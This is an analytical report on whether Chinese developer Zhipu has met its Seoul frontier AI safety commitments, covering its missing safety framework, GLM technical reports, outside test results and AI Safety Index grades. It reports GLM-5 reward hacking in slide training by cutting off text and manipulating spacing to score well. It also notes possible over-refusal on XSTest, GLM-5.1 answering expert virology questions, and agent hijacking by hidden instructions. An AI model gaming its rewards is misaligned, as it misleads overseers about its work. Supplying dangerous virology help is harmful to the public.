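In March 2025, METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 11 of the 20 signatories. Seven had none: Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Nvidia and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR described IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

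By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia to its list of companies with a published framework, which left six signatories without one. Nvidia had signed the commitments almost nine months after Zhipu. The six were the three Chinese signatories and one company each from France, the United States and the United Arab Emirates.

METR records only whether a document exists and says that listing one does not mean it endorses the contents. It mentions documents that almost qualify, as it did for IBM and Samsung, but mentions none for Zhipu.

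The institute's finding makes it unlikely that METR overlooked a document that Zhipu published only in Chinese. Zhipu answered the institute's 2026 survey, which had nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so it had an obvious opportunity to point to any framework it had.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". It gave Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek the same advice in the same words, but only Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and so promised a framework.

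Zhipu also had templates to work from, including other companies' published frameworks and METR's example drafts, one of which is for "pre-frontier AI". METR invites developers to ask for help.

### The Chinese industry commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains the English text and the list of signatories. Zhipu is listed under its legal name, alongside large technology groups such as Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the model developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and 01.AI. At the time, Zhipu was the only company that had signed both these and the Seoul commitments.

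The commitments are voluntary, but they have official backing. According to Singer, an industry consortium guided by China's industry ministry led the work on them, and a think tank under the ministry announced them. He adds that the same consortium's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has some reason to treat the commitments as a preview of regulation.

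There are six commitments. Companies promise to:

- appoint a person responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams and manage risks throughout a model's life;
- have experts attack their models to find weaknesses before every release or update;
- protect training data against tampering, and encrypt and restrict access to users' data;
- monitor the hardware and software that run their models, with regular penetration tests and a plan for incidents;
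- disclose their safety measures and tell the public about each model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks;
- study the risks of newer applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and robots.

The closest equivalent to a Seoul threshold is also in the first commitment, under which companies should "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline could work as a threshold, but the Chinese text, unlike the Seoul one, does not commit companies to explaining how they chose it, publishing it or halting development when a model crosses it.

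The two texts also differ on what companies should test. For large models, the Chinese commitments give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could test all these areas thoroughly without checking whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

The Chinese text's commitment on publication is broader but looser. Companies can tell the public about risks through "model documentation, service agreements, or others". It sets no deadline and requires no single document, so an outsider cannot show on a given day that a company has failed to comply. Zhipu could satisfy much of this commitment with a few paragraphs on a model's download page.

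The Chinese commitments go further than the Seoul ones on data and infrastructure. They also include "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which matters more to Zhipu than to most Seoul signatories because Zhipu publishes the weights of its leading models. The text does not specify which measures are appropriate.

Singer suggests that Chinese policymakers may have found red lines too restrictive when they wanted to show support for AI as a source of growth. He also thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because parts of the wording are identical. If so, the drafters probably left out the halting procedure deliberately.

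An expanded version followed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It added a commitment to international cooperation and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. It kept the wording on baselines and still did not require a published framework. The think tank behind it planned to promote compliance through disclosures and testing. It is unclear whether Zhipu has made a disclosure under either version. Even a full disclosure would not have replaced the Seoul framework unless it included thresholds and a procedure for halting.

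### Safety in the GLM technical reports

Zhipu publishes a technical report with each major model, mainly to explain how it trained the model and how well the model performs. Companies such as Anthropic also publish a system card, a separate document that covers safety tests. A technical report with a substantial safety chapter could serve the same purpose.

*GLM-4.5* (August 2025) has a short safety evaluation section with results on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. GLM-4.5 averaged 89.9 out of 100, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (89.7) and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (both 90.5).

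| SafetyBench category | GLM-4.5 | Rank among seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 96.7 | 3rd |
| Mental health | 94.7 | 5th |
| Ethics and morality | 94.3 | 2nd |
| Privacy and property | 92.0 | 3rd |
| Illegal activities | 91.0 | 4th |
| Offensiveness | 83.0 | 6th |
| Unfairness and bias | 77.4 | 2nd |

Zhipu singled out unfairness and bias as the area that needed improvement. That was GLM-4.5's lowest score, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. GLM-4.5's weakest category relative to the other models was offensiveness, where it beat only an older DeepSeek model. Zhipu did not comment on this.

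These results provide little evidence about severe risks. Zhipu wrote that GLM-4.5 "performs well in preventing responses related to Illegal Activities", but a multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list. The same model might still write working malware when a user asks. None of the seven categories covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure or loss of human control.

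Six months later, in February 2026, the GLM-5 Team, drawn from Zhipu and Tsinghua University, published *GLM-5* (2026), which no longer had a safety section and included no safety benchmark. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Zhipu designed it to plan and carry out long programming tasks with little human help. The team evaluated its general abilities in five areas: translation, multilingual dialogue, following instructions, factual knowledge and the use of software tools.

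The description of the training has the same gap. The team listed three goals for the last round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers. The answers were meant to be correct, to sound empathetic and natural, and to do the particular task well, such as a translation or a piece of role-play. The list did not include refusing dangerous requests.

Zhipu may still have trained GLM-5 to refuse harmful requests without describing that training. GLM-5.2, the model's June 2026 successor, refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests that US government testers gave it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 must have learned to refuse them somewhere in its training.

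### A cyber result without a threshold

The GLM-5 report includes one result that would belong in a safety framework: the model's score on CyberGym, which tests how well AI agents handle real software vulnerabilities. GLM-5 solved 43.2 per cent of the 1,507 tasks, while GLM-4.7, the previous model, solved 23.5 per cent. Of the models with a published score in the comparison, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better, at 50.6 per cent.

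The team listed CyberGym among the coding benchmarks and called the result "a significant improvement". It did not discuss what the near-doubling meant for misuse, or whether a higher score would have changed its decision to publish the weights.

If Zhipu had a framework that set, for example, a threshold of 40 per cent on CyberGym, GLM-4.7 would have been well below it and GLM-5 just above. Zhipu would then have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing GLM-5. That would have been difficult, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals.

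Zhipu published even less about the cyber capabilities of its next model, GLM-5.2. CAISI compared its own tests of the model with Zhipu's reported results and found that Zhipu had given none for cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take control of an AI agent. Zhipu's claims concerned general capability, especially coding.

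*GLM-5* also reports a problem that is indirectly relevant to safety. While training the model to design presentation slides, the team noticed reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task properly. GLM-5 had learned to cut off text that did not fit and to manipulate the spacing. The team treated this as a problem of slide quality and changed the rendering software to close the loopholes. Safety researchers worry about reward hacking because a more capable model could pass a safety test in the same way.

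The team also wrote that before announcing GLM-5, Zhipu offered it anonymously as Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Zhipu wanted feedback unbiased by its brand, and reported that a quarter of users guessed the model was an unreleased version of Claude. The team did not mention any risk assessment before this test, although the Seoul commitments call for one before deployment. Until Zhipu revealed its name, users could not know that the model's developer had signed the commitments.

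### Zhipu's own claims about the frontier

Zhipu's publications make it hard to argue that its models fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI. In *ChatGLM* (2024), released a month after the Seoul summit, the company claimed that its GLM-4 models matched GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in some cases outperformed them.

*GLM-5* made equally strong claims, describing the model as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across eight benchmarks and better than Gemini 3 Pro. It also said the anonymous release had ended doubts about "whether Chinese LLMs could compete at the frontier level".

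CAISI rated GLM-5.2 lower than Zhipu did. It found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Zhipu placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Zhipu could use CAISI's figures to argue that GLM-5.2 fell short of the definition, but that would contradict its own marketing.

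### What the chief executive has signed

Peng Zhang has taken a stronger position on extreme risks than the company has in its technical reports. He signed a warning about existential risks in 2024 and later the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses human abilities until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute counts endorsement of the statement as one of its ten indicators under Information Sharing.

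The statement concerns a technology that does not yet exist and sets no rules for the models Zhipu is releasing now. *GLM-5* opens by referring to "the pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence". Zhipu could pursue that and still support a ban on superintelligence if it could tell when its models were approaching the point where it should stop. A framework would explain how Zhipu would determine this.

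### Zhipu's record against the Seoul commitments

The table below compares each commitment with the public evidence. Promises to set out thresholds or procedures count as "not met" if Zhipu has published none, because the companies agreed to demonstrate compliance through their frameworks. "Cannot be told" applies to conduct inside the company when the public evidence is too thin or contradictory to judge it.

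| Commitment | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Not met | METR listed none in March or December 2025; the Future of Life Institute found none in July 2026 |
| I. Risk assessment | Partly met | Zhipu reported testing GLM-4 for cyberattack capability and manipulation, and published SafetyBench results for GLM-4.5; *GLM-5* has a cyber score but no assessment of risk |
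| II. Thresholds | Not met | No framework sets any out; in 2024 Zhipu declined to say what capability level would lead it to withhold weights |
| III. Safeguards | Partly met | GLM-5.2 refuses many harmful requests, and the institute credits Zhipu with some protection against threats from internal use; no published plan ties safeguards to thresholds |
| IV. Halting | Not met | No published procedure; in 2024 Zhipu left blank a survey question about pausing development |
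| V. Investment | Cannot be told | The institute credits some safety research built into products; spending on severe risks is unknown |
| VI. Internal governance | Cannot be told | Zhipu reported a risk committee in 2024; in 2026 the institute found no clear governance structure |
| VII. Public transparency | Partly met | Detailed reports on training and capabilities, but little on severe risks |
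| VIII. Role of outsiders | Partly met | In 2024 Zhipu named an outside company that had tested for dangerous capabilities; there is no framework for outsiders to help assess |

The "partly met" marks are generous. For commitment I, the published tests cover only some risks and some models, and the evidence on GLM-4 comes partly from Zhipu's own survey answers. The mark for commitment VIII is based entirely on those answers.

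Commitment III is the hardest to assess. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results do not show whether Zhipu adds filters to its paid service.

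If Zhipu published a framework now, its marks for commitments II and IV could change to "met", although it would still have missed the February 2025 deadline. Its marks for investment and internal governance would change only if it also disclosed budgets, staffing and who has the authority to stop a release.

### Zhipu's explanation

Zhipu has given no known public explanation for the missing framework. METR's list includes no reasons for any company without a framework, and the institute's July 2026 summary of Zhipu doesn't include an explanation either. The closest statement on record is "Not convenient to disclose", Zhipu's answer when the institute asked about capability levels in 2024. That was before the deadline, and the question was not about the framework itself.

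Singer's suggestion about red lines concerns the drafting of the Chinese industry commitments, so it probably doesn't explain the missed deadline. Zhipu had accepted the Seoul text, including its red lines, seven months before it signed the Chinese commitments.

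## The 2026 grades: a D-minus in July

The fourth edition of the AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, gave Zhipu a D-minus and a score of 0.88, down from a D and 1.12 in December 2025. Zhipu came fifth of nine companies. The July edition is the latest known, and the Future of Life Institute still lists it on its home page.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July score |
|---|---|---|---|
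| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Zhipu was not the only company whose grade fell. Of the eight companies in both editions, four dropped at least one letter step and only Meta gained one. Alibaba Cloud kept its D-minus, but its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87. Part of Zhipu's decline may therefore have come from reviewers expecting more than they did seven months earlier.

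Zhipu's lead over Alibaba Cloud means very little. If one of seven reviewers changed an F to a D-minus in one domain, a company's overall score would rise by about 0.017, which is more than Zhipu's lead. The two companies received the same letter grade in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud did better in the sixth, Governance and Accountability.

### Risk Assessment: F

In this domain, reviewers looked at Zhipu's testing of GLM-5, then its flagship. The Future of Life Institute found almost nothing to list for Zhipu.

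| Indicator | Finding on Zhipu |
|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | No details of any evaluation for biological or chemical weapons, automated AI research, scheming or manipulation; one cyber benchmark score |
| Elicitation (efforts to bring out a model's full abilities during testing) | Not mentioned |
| Human uplift trials (experiments on whether a model helps people cause harm) | Not mentioned |
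| Independent review of safety evaluations | Not mentioned |
| External testing before release | None commissioned, according to Zhipu's survey answer |
| Rewards for reporting flaws in model behaviour | No public programme found |

The cyber score was GLM-5's 43.2 per cent on CyberGym. Institute staff included it but told reviewers it was "not related to risk assessment", because Zhipu had reported it as a measure of ability. Staff also recorded that Zhipu had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies Zhipu ran some evaluations, but reviewers had no information about what the evaluations covered or their results.

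In 2024, Zhipu named an outside company that had tested for dangerous capabilities. But when the institute asked companies in 2026 about each outside evaluator and any financial or commercial ties to it, Zhipu replied that it had commissioned no external testing before release. It may have stopped using outside testers, or the more precise question may have excluded the kind of work it described in 2024.

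The frank answer probably did not lower Zhipu's grade much. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not return the survey, staff found no public mention of external testing by either, and both also got an F.

None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review or obtained an independent review of its own safety evaluations, so two of the six indicators did not help any company. The differences between companies came from the other four, especially the dangerous-capability evaluations.

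Zhipu would have needed to do little to reach a D-minus. xAI got one with a short model card for Grok 4.1, which reports results on biology, chemistry and cyber benchmarks and on tests of deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, which had no data on automated AI research. The grading scale gives a D for fragmented assessments and an F for no credible assessment. Zhipu already runs public benchmarks to promote its models, so it could produce a comparable set of risk results with fairly little work.

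Better grades require a company to connect its test results to a release decision. Meta, which got a D-plus, reported that its Muse Spark model without safeguards met the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats in its framework. It then explained why it considered the risk that remained with safeguards acceptable. Zhipu could publish the same tests, but without thresholds it could not show how the results affected a release.

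### Current Harms: C-minus

Zhipu's best grade was in Current Harms, where only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got higher grades. The benchmark results were for GLM-5.1, a later version than the GLM-5 model in the risk sheet. Only eight companies had results because there were none for Meta's Muse Spark.

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.1 | Rank among eight | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
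| HELM Safety | Five tests of harmful answers, social bias and balance between caution and helpfulness | 0.81 | 6th | 0.98 (Alibaba Cloud) |
| AIR-Bench | Share of harmful requests refused, across 314 risk categories | 0.94 | 1st | 0.94 (Zhipu) |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.58 | joint 3rd | 0.62 (Anthropic) |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | Six tests, including resistance to attacks on AI agents and honesty under pressure | 54.5 | 4th | 34.8 (Anthropic) |

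AIR-Bench contains 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. GLM-5.1 refused slightly more of them than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.93. Chinese rules that require models to refuse some kinds of request may have helped, but they cannot alone explain Zhipu's result, because DeepSeek works under the same rules and scored only 0.78.

GLM-5.1's results within HELM Safety were uneven, which the averages don't show. It had a perfect score on social bias and 0.99 on a set of adversarial prompts, but only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model can be helpful without being harmful. The next-lowest model scored 0.75. A low XSTest score can mean that a model refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous. That would fit with GLM-5.1's many refusals on AIR-Bench, but it also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, another part of HELM Safety, so excessive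 caution doesn't fully explain its low scores.

The most worrying result comes from the dashboard, where GLM-5.1 scored 98.4 on a test of expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so this presumably means that it refused almost none of them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse, at 99.5, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3. Evidently, a model can refuse most of AIR-Bench's requests and still help with dangerous virology. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models, which is consistent with GLM-5.1's score.

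GLM-5.1 did much better on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. It scored 15.8, the second-best result after GPT-5.5's 9.9 (lower is better).

All these results are for the model as Zhipu released it, before anyone retrains it. Staff noted that Zhipu had published the full weights of its flagship with no safeguards against tampering. Open weights also appeared as an advantage under user privacy, because customers can run the model on their own machines without sending data to Zhipu. The reviewers had to decide for themselves how to weigh the privacy advantage against the tampering risk.

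The other privacy evidence had become worse for Zhipu. In 2024, reviewers credited it with not training on users' conversations by default, based on its survey answer. In 2026, staff cited its privacy policy as evidence that it did train on them by default. They also recorded that a Chinese government cybersecurity centre had named Zhipu's chatbot, Qingyan, for collecting more information than users had authorised.

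That was the only safety incident listed for Zhipu. Other companies had much more serious entries, including lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to chatbots from OpenAI and Google, and sexualised images of children generated by xAI's Grok. The difference may partly reflect how much attention English-language media and courts give to American products.

Zhipu got a "yes" on watermarking because a Chinese national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content. Staff found no watermarking by Anthropic. This supports the institute's comment that Zhipu's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment".

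### An incident-response answer in the wrong place

The Future of Life Institute praised Zhipu for "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", but the grading sheet lists no such measures under Zhipu. It lists several under Alibaba Cloud and gives question 32 of the company survey as the source, although Alibaba Cloud did not return the survey.

The answers are probably Zhipu's, because its entry is directly above Alibaba Cloud's in the sheet and it was the only Chinese company to respond. But staff could also have carried the text over from an earlier edition.

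The company that gave the answers, whichever it was, said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It said it could also quickly restrict individual capabilities, such as web browsing. It reported holding at least one live emergency drill and having a written response plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock. For risks such as biological and cyber threats, it said it had government contacts and a procedure for communicating with them within 24 hours.

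If Zhipu has all this, it is better prepared for an emergency than its overall grade suggests. But the rollback would work only on Zhipu's own service, not on copies of GLM-5 that others had already downloaded.

The misplaced entry may also have affected the grading. Reviewers had the survey answers as well as the sheets, so they could have noticed the mistake, but any who relied on the sheet alone would have credited Alibaba Cloud.

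### Safety Frameworks: D-minus without a framework

Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral were the four companies, out of nine, with no published safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave the four some credit for the safety pledges they had signed, though one reviewer considered these pledges "generic". Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud gained a little more for having dedicated safety teams.

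The grades suggest that the safety teams made the difference between an F and a D-minus.

| Company | Published framework | Commitments listed in the frameworks sheet | Credit for a safety team | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Not applicable | No | D |
| Zhipu | No | Chinese industry commitments | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | Chinese industry commitments | Yes | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Chinese industry commitments | No | F |
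| Mistral | No | Seoul commitments | No | F |

DeepSeek had signed the same Chinese commitments as Zhipu and still got an F. So did Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments. Signing may have raised their scores above zero, but not to the 0.7 needed for a D-minus.

Staff listed the Seoul commitments under Mistral but not under Zhipu, although Zhipu had signed them too. They grouped the three Chinese companies under one heading and described only the Chinese industry commitments there, which they called "just for reference". The Seoul commitments are an indicator under Information Sharing, but not every reviewer graded every domain, so a reviewer could have graded Zhipu's missing framework without a reminder on the sheet that Zhipu had promised to publish one.

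There is a reasonable case for giving some credit, because a zero for every company without a framework would hide differences between them. A company with people working on safety is better placed to manage risks than one without, and assigning staff and resources is part of the Seoul commitments. Signing also gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. The institute adds that Chinese companies may express their intentions by following draft laws and government standards, where American companies would publish a voluntary policy.

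One argument against is that the domain is defined as evaluating "published safety frameworks". A safety team is relevant to how a company governs risk, but reviewers can't learn from its existence what the company's thresholds are or what would stop a release. Another is that Zhipu said in 2024 that 48 of its 50 safety staff worked on content security. If that is still roughly true, the team spends most of its time on what the chatbot says to users, while the domain is mainly about other risks.

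Credit for signing is particularly hard to defend in Zhipu's case. Zhipu scored 0.35 in December 2024, before its framework was due. In June 2026, when reviewers received the evidence, the framework it had promised to publish was almost sixteen months overdue, yet its score at least doubled, to 0.7 or more. A signature can count as evidence of good intentions before the deadline, but afterwards it should count against a company that has not kept the commitment.

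The small gap between Zhipu and xAI also gives companies little incentive to publish a framework. xAI published one and exposed it to criticism, but finished only one letter step above Zhipu, which had published none.

Zhipu would have received a D-minus overall even without the credit. With a zero for Safety Frameworks, its overall score would have been between about 0.71 and 0.76.

### Existential Safety: F

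Six companies, including Zhipu and Meta, got an F in this domain. Reviewers noted that Meta had started to engage with frontier risks, but they found "little evidence of engagement with existential safety concerns" or "little credible strategy" at the other five. The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, got only a D-plus, mainly for their research and support for outside researchers.

The harshest criticism of Zhipu concerned its reliance on the government. The Future of Life Institute reported the view that deferring entirely to official guidance is "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, and urged Zhipu to do more safety research of its own. It used the same words for Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so the criticism applied more to a common approach among Chinese companies than to Zhipu specifically.

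Zhipu could respond that following the government is a sensible strategy in China. A company there needs official approval to offer its models to the public, and the penalties for breaking the rules are far heavier than any attached to the Seoul commitments. The institute notes that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because regulators expect different things of them.

That defence works for privacy and content labelling, where detailed rules exist. It is much weaker for existential risks, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier AI risks. Policy guidance calls for regular testing for loss of control, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

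"Complete passivity" is still somewhat too strong for Zhipu's overall conduct. The institute also credited the company with "some proactive safety research built into products" and with measures against threats from the internal use of its models. One of the domain's four indicators covers such internal monitoring. The reviewers evidently thought these efforts fell far short of a plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

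No public reply from Zhipu to the July grade or to this criticism is known.

### Governance and Accountability: F

Three of this domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the institute found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel at Zhipu. In 2024, Zhipu reported both a risk committee and an anonymous channel for staff, and scored 1.18. It may have abolished them since, or it may not have described them in enough detail for the 2026 reviewers, although the survey included 16 questions on whistleblowing policy.

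Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had shared details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

Reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with so little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral. Others pointed out that these companies also had no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation. An absence of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, because employees without a safe way to raise concerns may keep quiet.

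Alibaba Cloud got a D-minus in this domain even though reviewers noted retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Zhipu had no such case on record and got an F. Alibaba may have graded higher because it had a written policy to assess, since reviewers commented that its record was inconsistent with its policy. If so, Zhipu could improve its grade by publishing a policy, as the institute recommends, although that would reveal little about how the company treats people who use the policy.

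### Information Sharing: D

The institute called Zhipu "more transparent than its Chinese peers". Zhipu was the only one of the three Chinese companies to return the survey, and its chief executive had signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, both of which count in this domain.

Zhipu did poorly on technical disclosure. It had published neither its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) nor a specification of how its models should behave. Anthropic had published both, OpenAI only a specification, and xAI some of its prompts. The other companies, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published neither.

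The grades did not clearly show Zhipu's advantage over its Chinese peers. Alibaba Cloud also got a D without answering the survey, and DeepSeek got a D-minus. The institute's praise also varied by topic, and it credited Alibaba Cloud with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

The choice of indicators puts Chinese companies at some disadvantage. Two of the ten indicators are reporting to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a company based in Beijing has less reason to do either. The Seoul indicator doesn't have this problem, since Zhipu chose to sign the commitments. Any company can also publish its system prompts and behaviour specifications, wherever it is based.

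### Zhipu's grades across the four editions

Zhipu had no published framework in any edition, yet its overall score has moved up and down by as much as half a point.

| Edition | Zhipu's grade | Score | Companies | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D | 1.11 | 6 | 42 |
| July 2025 | F | 0.62 | 7 | 33 |
| December 2025 | D | 1.12 | 8 | 35 |
| July 2026 | D- | 0.88 | 9 | 37 |

The fall from 1.12 to 0.88 means that Zhipu's six domain scores fell by a total of about 1.4 points. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard shows a trend only for the overall grade, but a comparison with the first edition, when Zhipu's overall score was almost the same as in December 2025, gives some idea of which domain scores fell. The July 2026 ranges below are derived from the letter grades.

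| Domain | December 2024 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.55) | F (below 0.7) | Down by more than 0.85 |
| Current Harms | D+ (1.50) | C- (1.7 to 2.0) | Up by 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Safety Frameworks | F (0.35) | D- (0.7 to 1.0) | Up by 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Existential Safety | F (0) | F (below 0.7) | Up by less than 0.7 |
| Governance and Accountability | D (1.18) | F (below 0.7) | Down by more than 0.48 |
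| Information Sharing | C (2.17) | D (1.0 to 1.3) | Down by 0.87 to 1.17 |

The only losses over the whole period were in Risk Assessment, Information Sharing and Governance. Some of those losses may date from before December 2025, so the table does not show how much each domain contributed to the latest fall.

The drop in Risk Assessment is the easiest to explain. In its 2024 survey answers, Zhipu reported forecasting dangerous capabilities, consulting experts and using an outside tester. In 2026, reviewers had a technical report with no risk assessment and a statement that Zhipu had commissioned no external tests. The evidence for the earlier practices came mostly from Zhipu itself, so the lower grade does not prove that its testing got worse.

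The drop in Information Sharing is due more to changes in the index. In 2024, companies earned credit in the equivalent domain for acknowledging catastrophic risks and not fighting regulation, which helped Zhipu. The 2026 grade also depends on specific documents that Zhipu has not published.

Both indicators added in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain, but Zhipu's grade there was higher than in 2024, when reviewers had only one benchmark result for its flagship. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined the review panel in 2026. The panel also included Yi Zeng, who is based in China, while the first panel had no member based there.

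## What other raters and trackers found

Few organisations that rate AI companies on safety have published a result for Zhipu. Some rate only companies with a safety framework, which excludes Zhipu, and others publish only totals for a group of companies. There is more evidence about Zhipu's models, because government institutes and private testers independently tested GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in 2026.

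### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI rates what companies have written about managing severe risks, and the AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's framework criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

The study covers only companies with a framework, and Zhipu has published none, so it is not one of the twelve. Its absence is not a low rating, but it still benefits Zhipu, because companies with weak frameworks received poor scores while Zhipu received no score.

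SaferAI also rates leading companies on its website. According to a 2025 TIME article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, these ratings assess companies' risk management protocols, "also known as responsible scaling policies". SaferAI has no known rating of Zhipu.

The index's reviewers had to apply SaferAI's criteria to companies without a framework. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) prepared a grading sheet on risk treatment, one of SaferAI's four dimensions. The only entry for three of the eight companies is "No safety framework publicly found". These must be Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, since the other five had frameworks.

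### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded companies specifically on their Seoul promises. It announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. The tracker covered all sixteen original signatories, including Zhipu. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

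The announcement does not give Zhipu's grade, but it was probably an F. Six companies received Fs, and on METR's list the following month, six of the original sixteen companies lacked a full framework. Four of those six, including Zhipu, had published nothing, and the other two were IBM and Samsung.

Unlike METR, The Midas Project also judged the contents of the frameworks and found that even OpenAI's and Microsoft's thresholds were vague. Companies can also weaken their frameworks after publishing them, which a list of published frameworks would not show. Reviewers for the July 2026 index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

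AI Lab Watch, a website that has rated AI companies' safety practices, has no known score for Zhipu. Neither this nor Zhipu's absence from SaferAI's study is evidence of good or bad conduct.

### SemiAnalysis's count of published safety tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, counted how often Chinese developers publish safety-test results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies, including Zhipu, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Indian Express.

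| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result matched to a specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| In neither group | 13 | 1.5% |

A result could cover harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic report on the count, adds that researchers looked for a number or a substantive conclusion in model cards, release notes and technical reports. They did not count general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it, and they did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions.

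Reuters did not say why 13 releases fell into neither group, but these rules may explain it. Researchers may have found some safety information on those releases that did not meet the standard, such as a result for a whole model family that they could not match to one release.

Reuters and Arab 48 give no separate figure for Zhipu. SemiAnalysis calculated company shares but warned against using them as a safety ranking, because companies name versions and sizes differently. For example, a company that releases a model in five sizes and publishes a safety result only for the largest has a share of 20 per cent, while a competitor that releases only the largest size and publishes the same result has a share of 100 per cent.

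Zhipu's GLM-4.5 probably counts among the 31 because Zhipu published SafetyBench scores for it. GLM-5 is harder to classify because Zhipu presented its cyber score as a coding result. GLM-5.2 probably belongs among the 813 because CAISI found no safety results from Zhipu for it.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer, including Zhipu, had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The index's reviewers had found the same gap in Zhipu's evidence on GLM-5.

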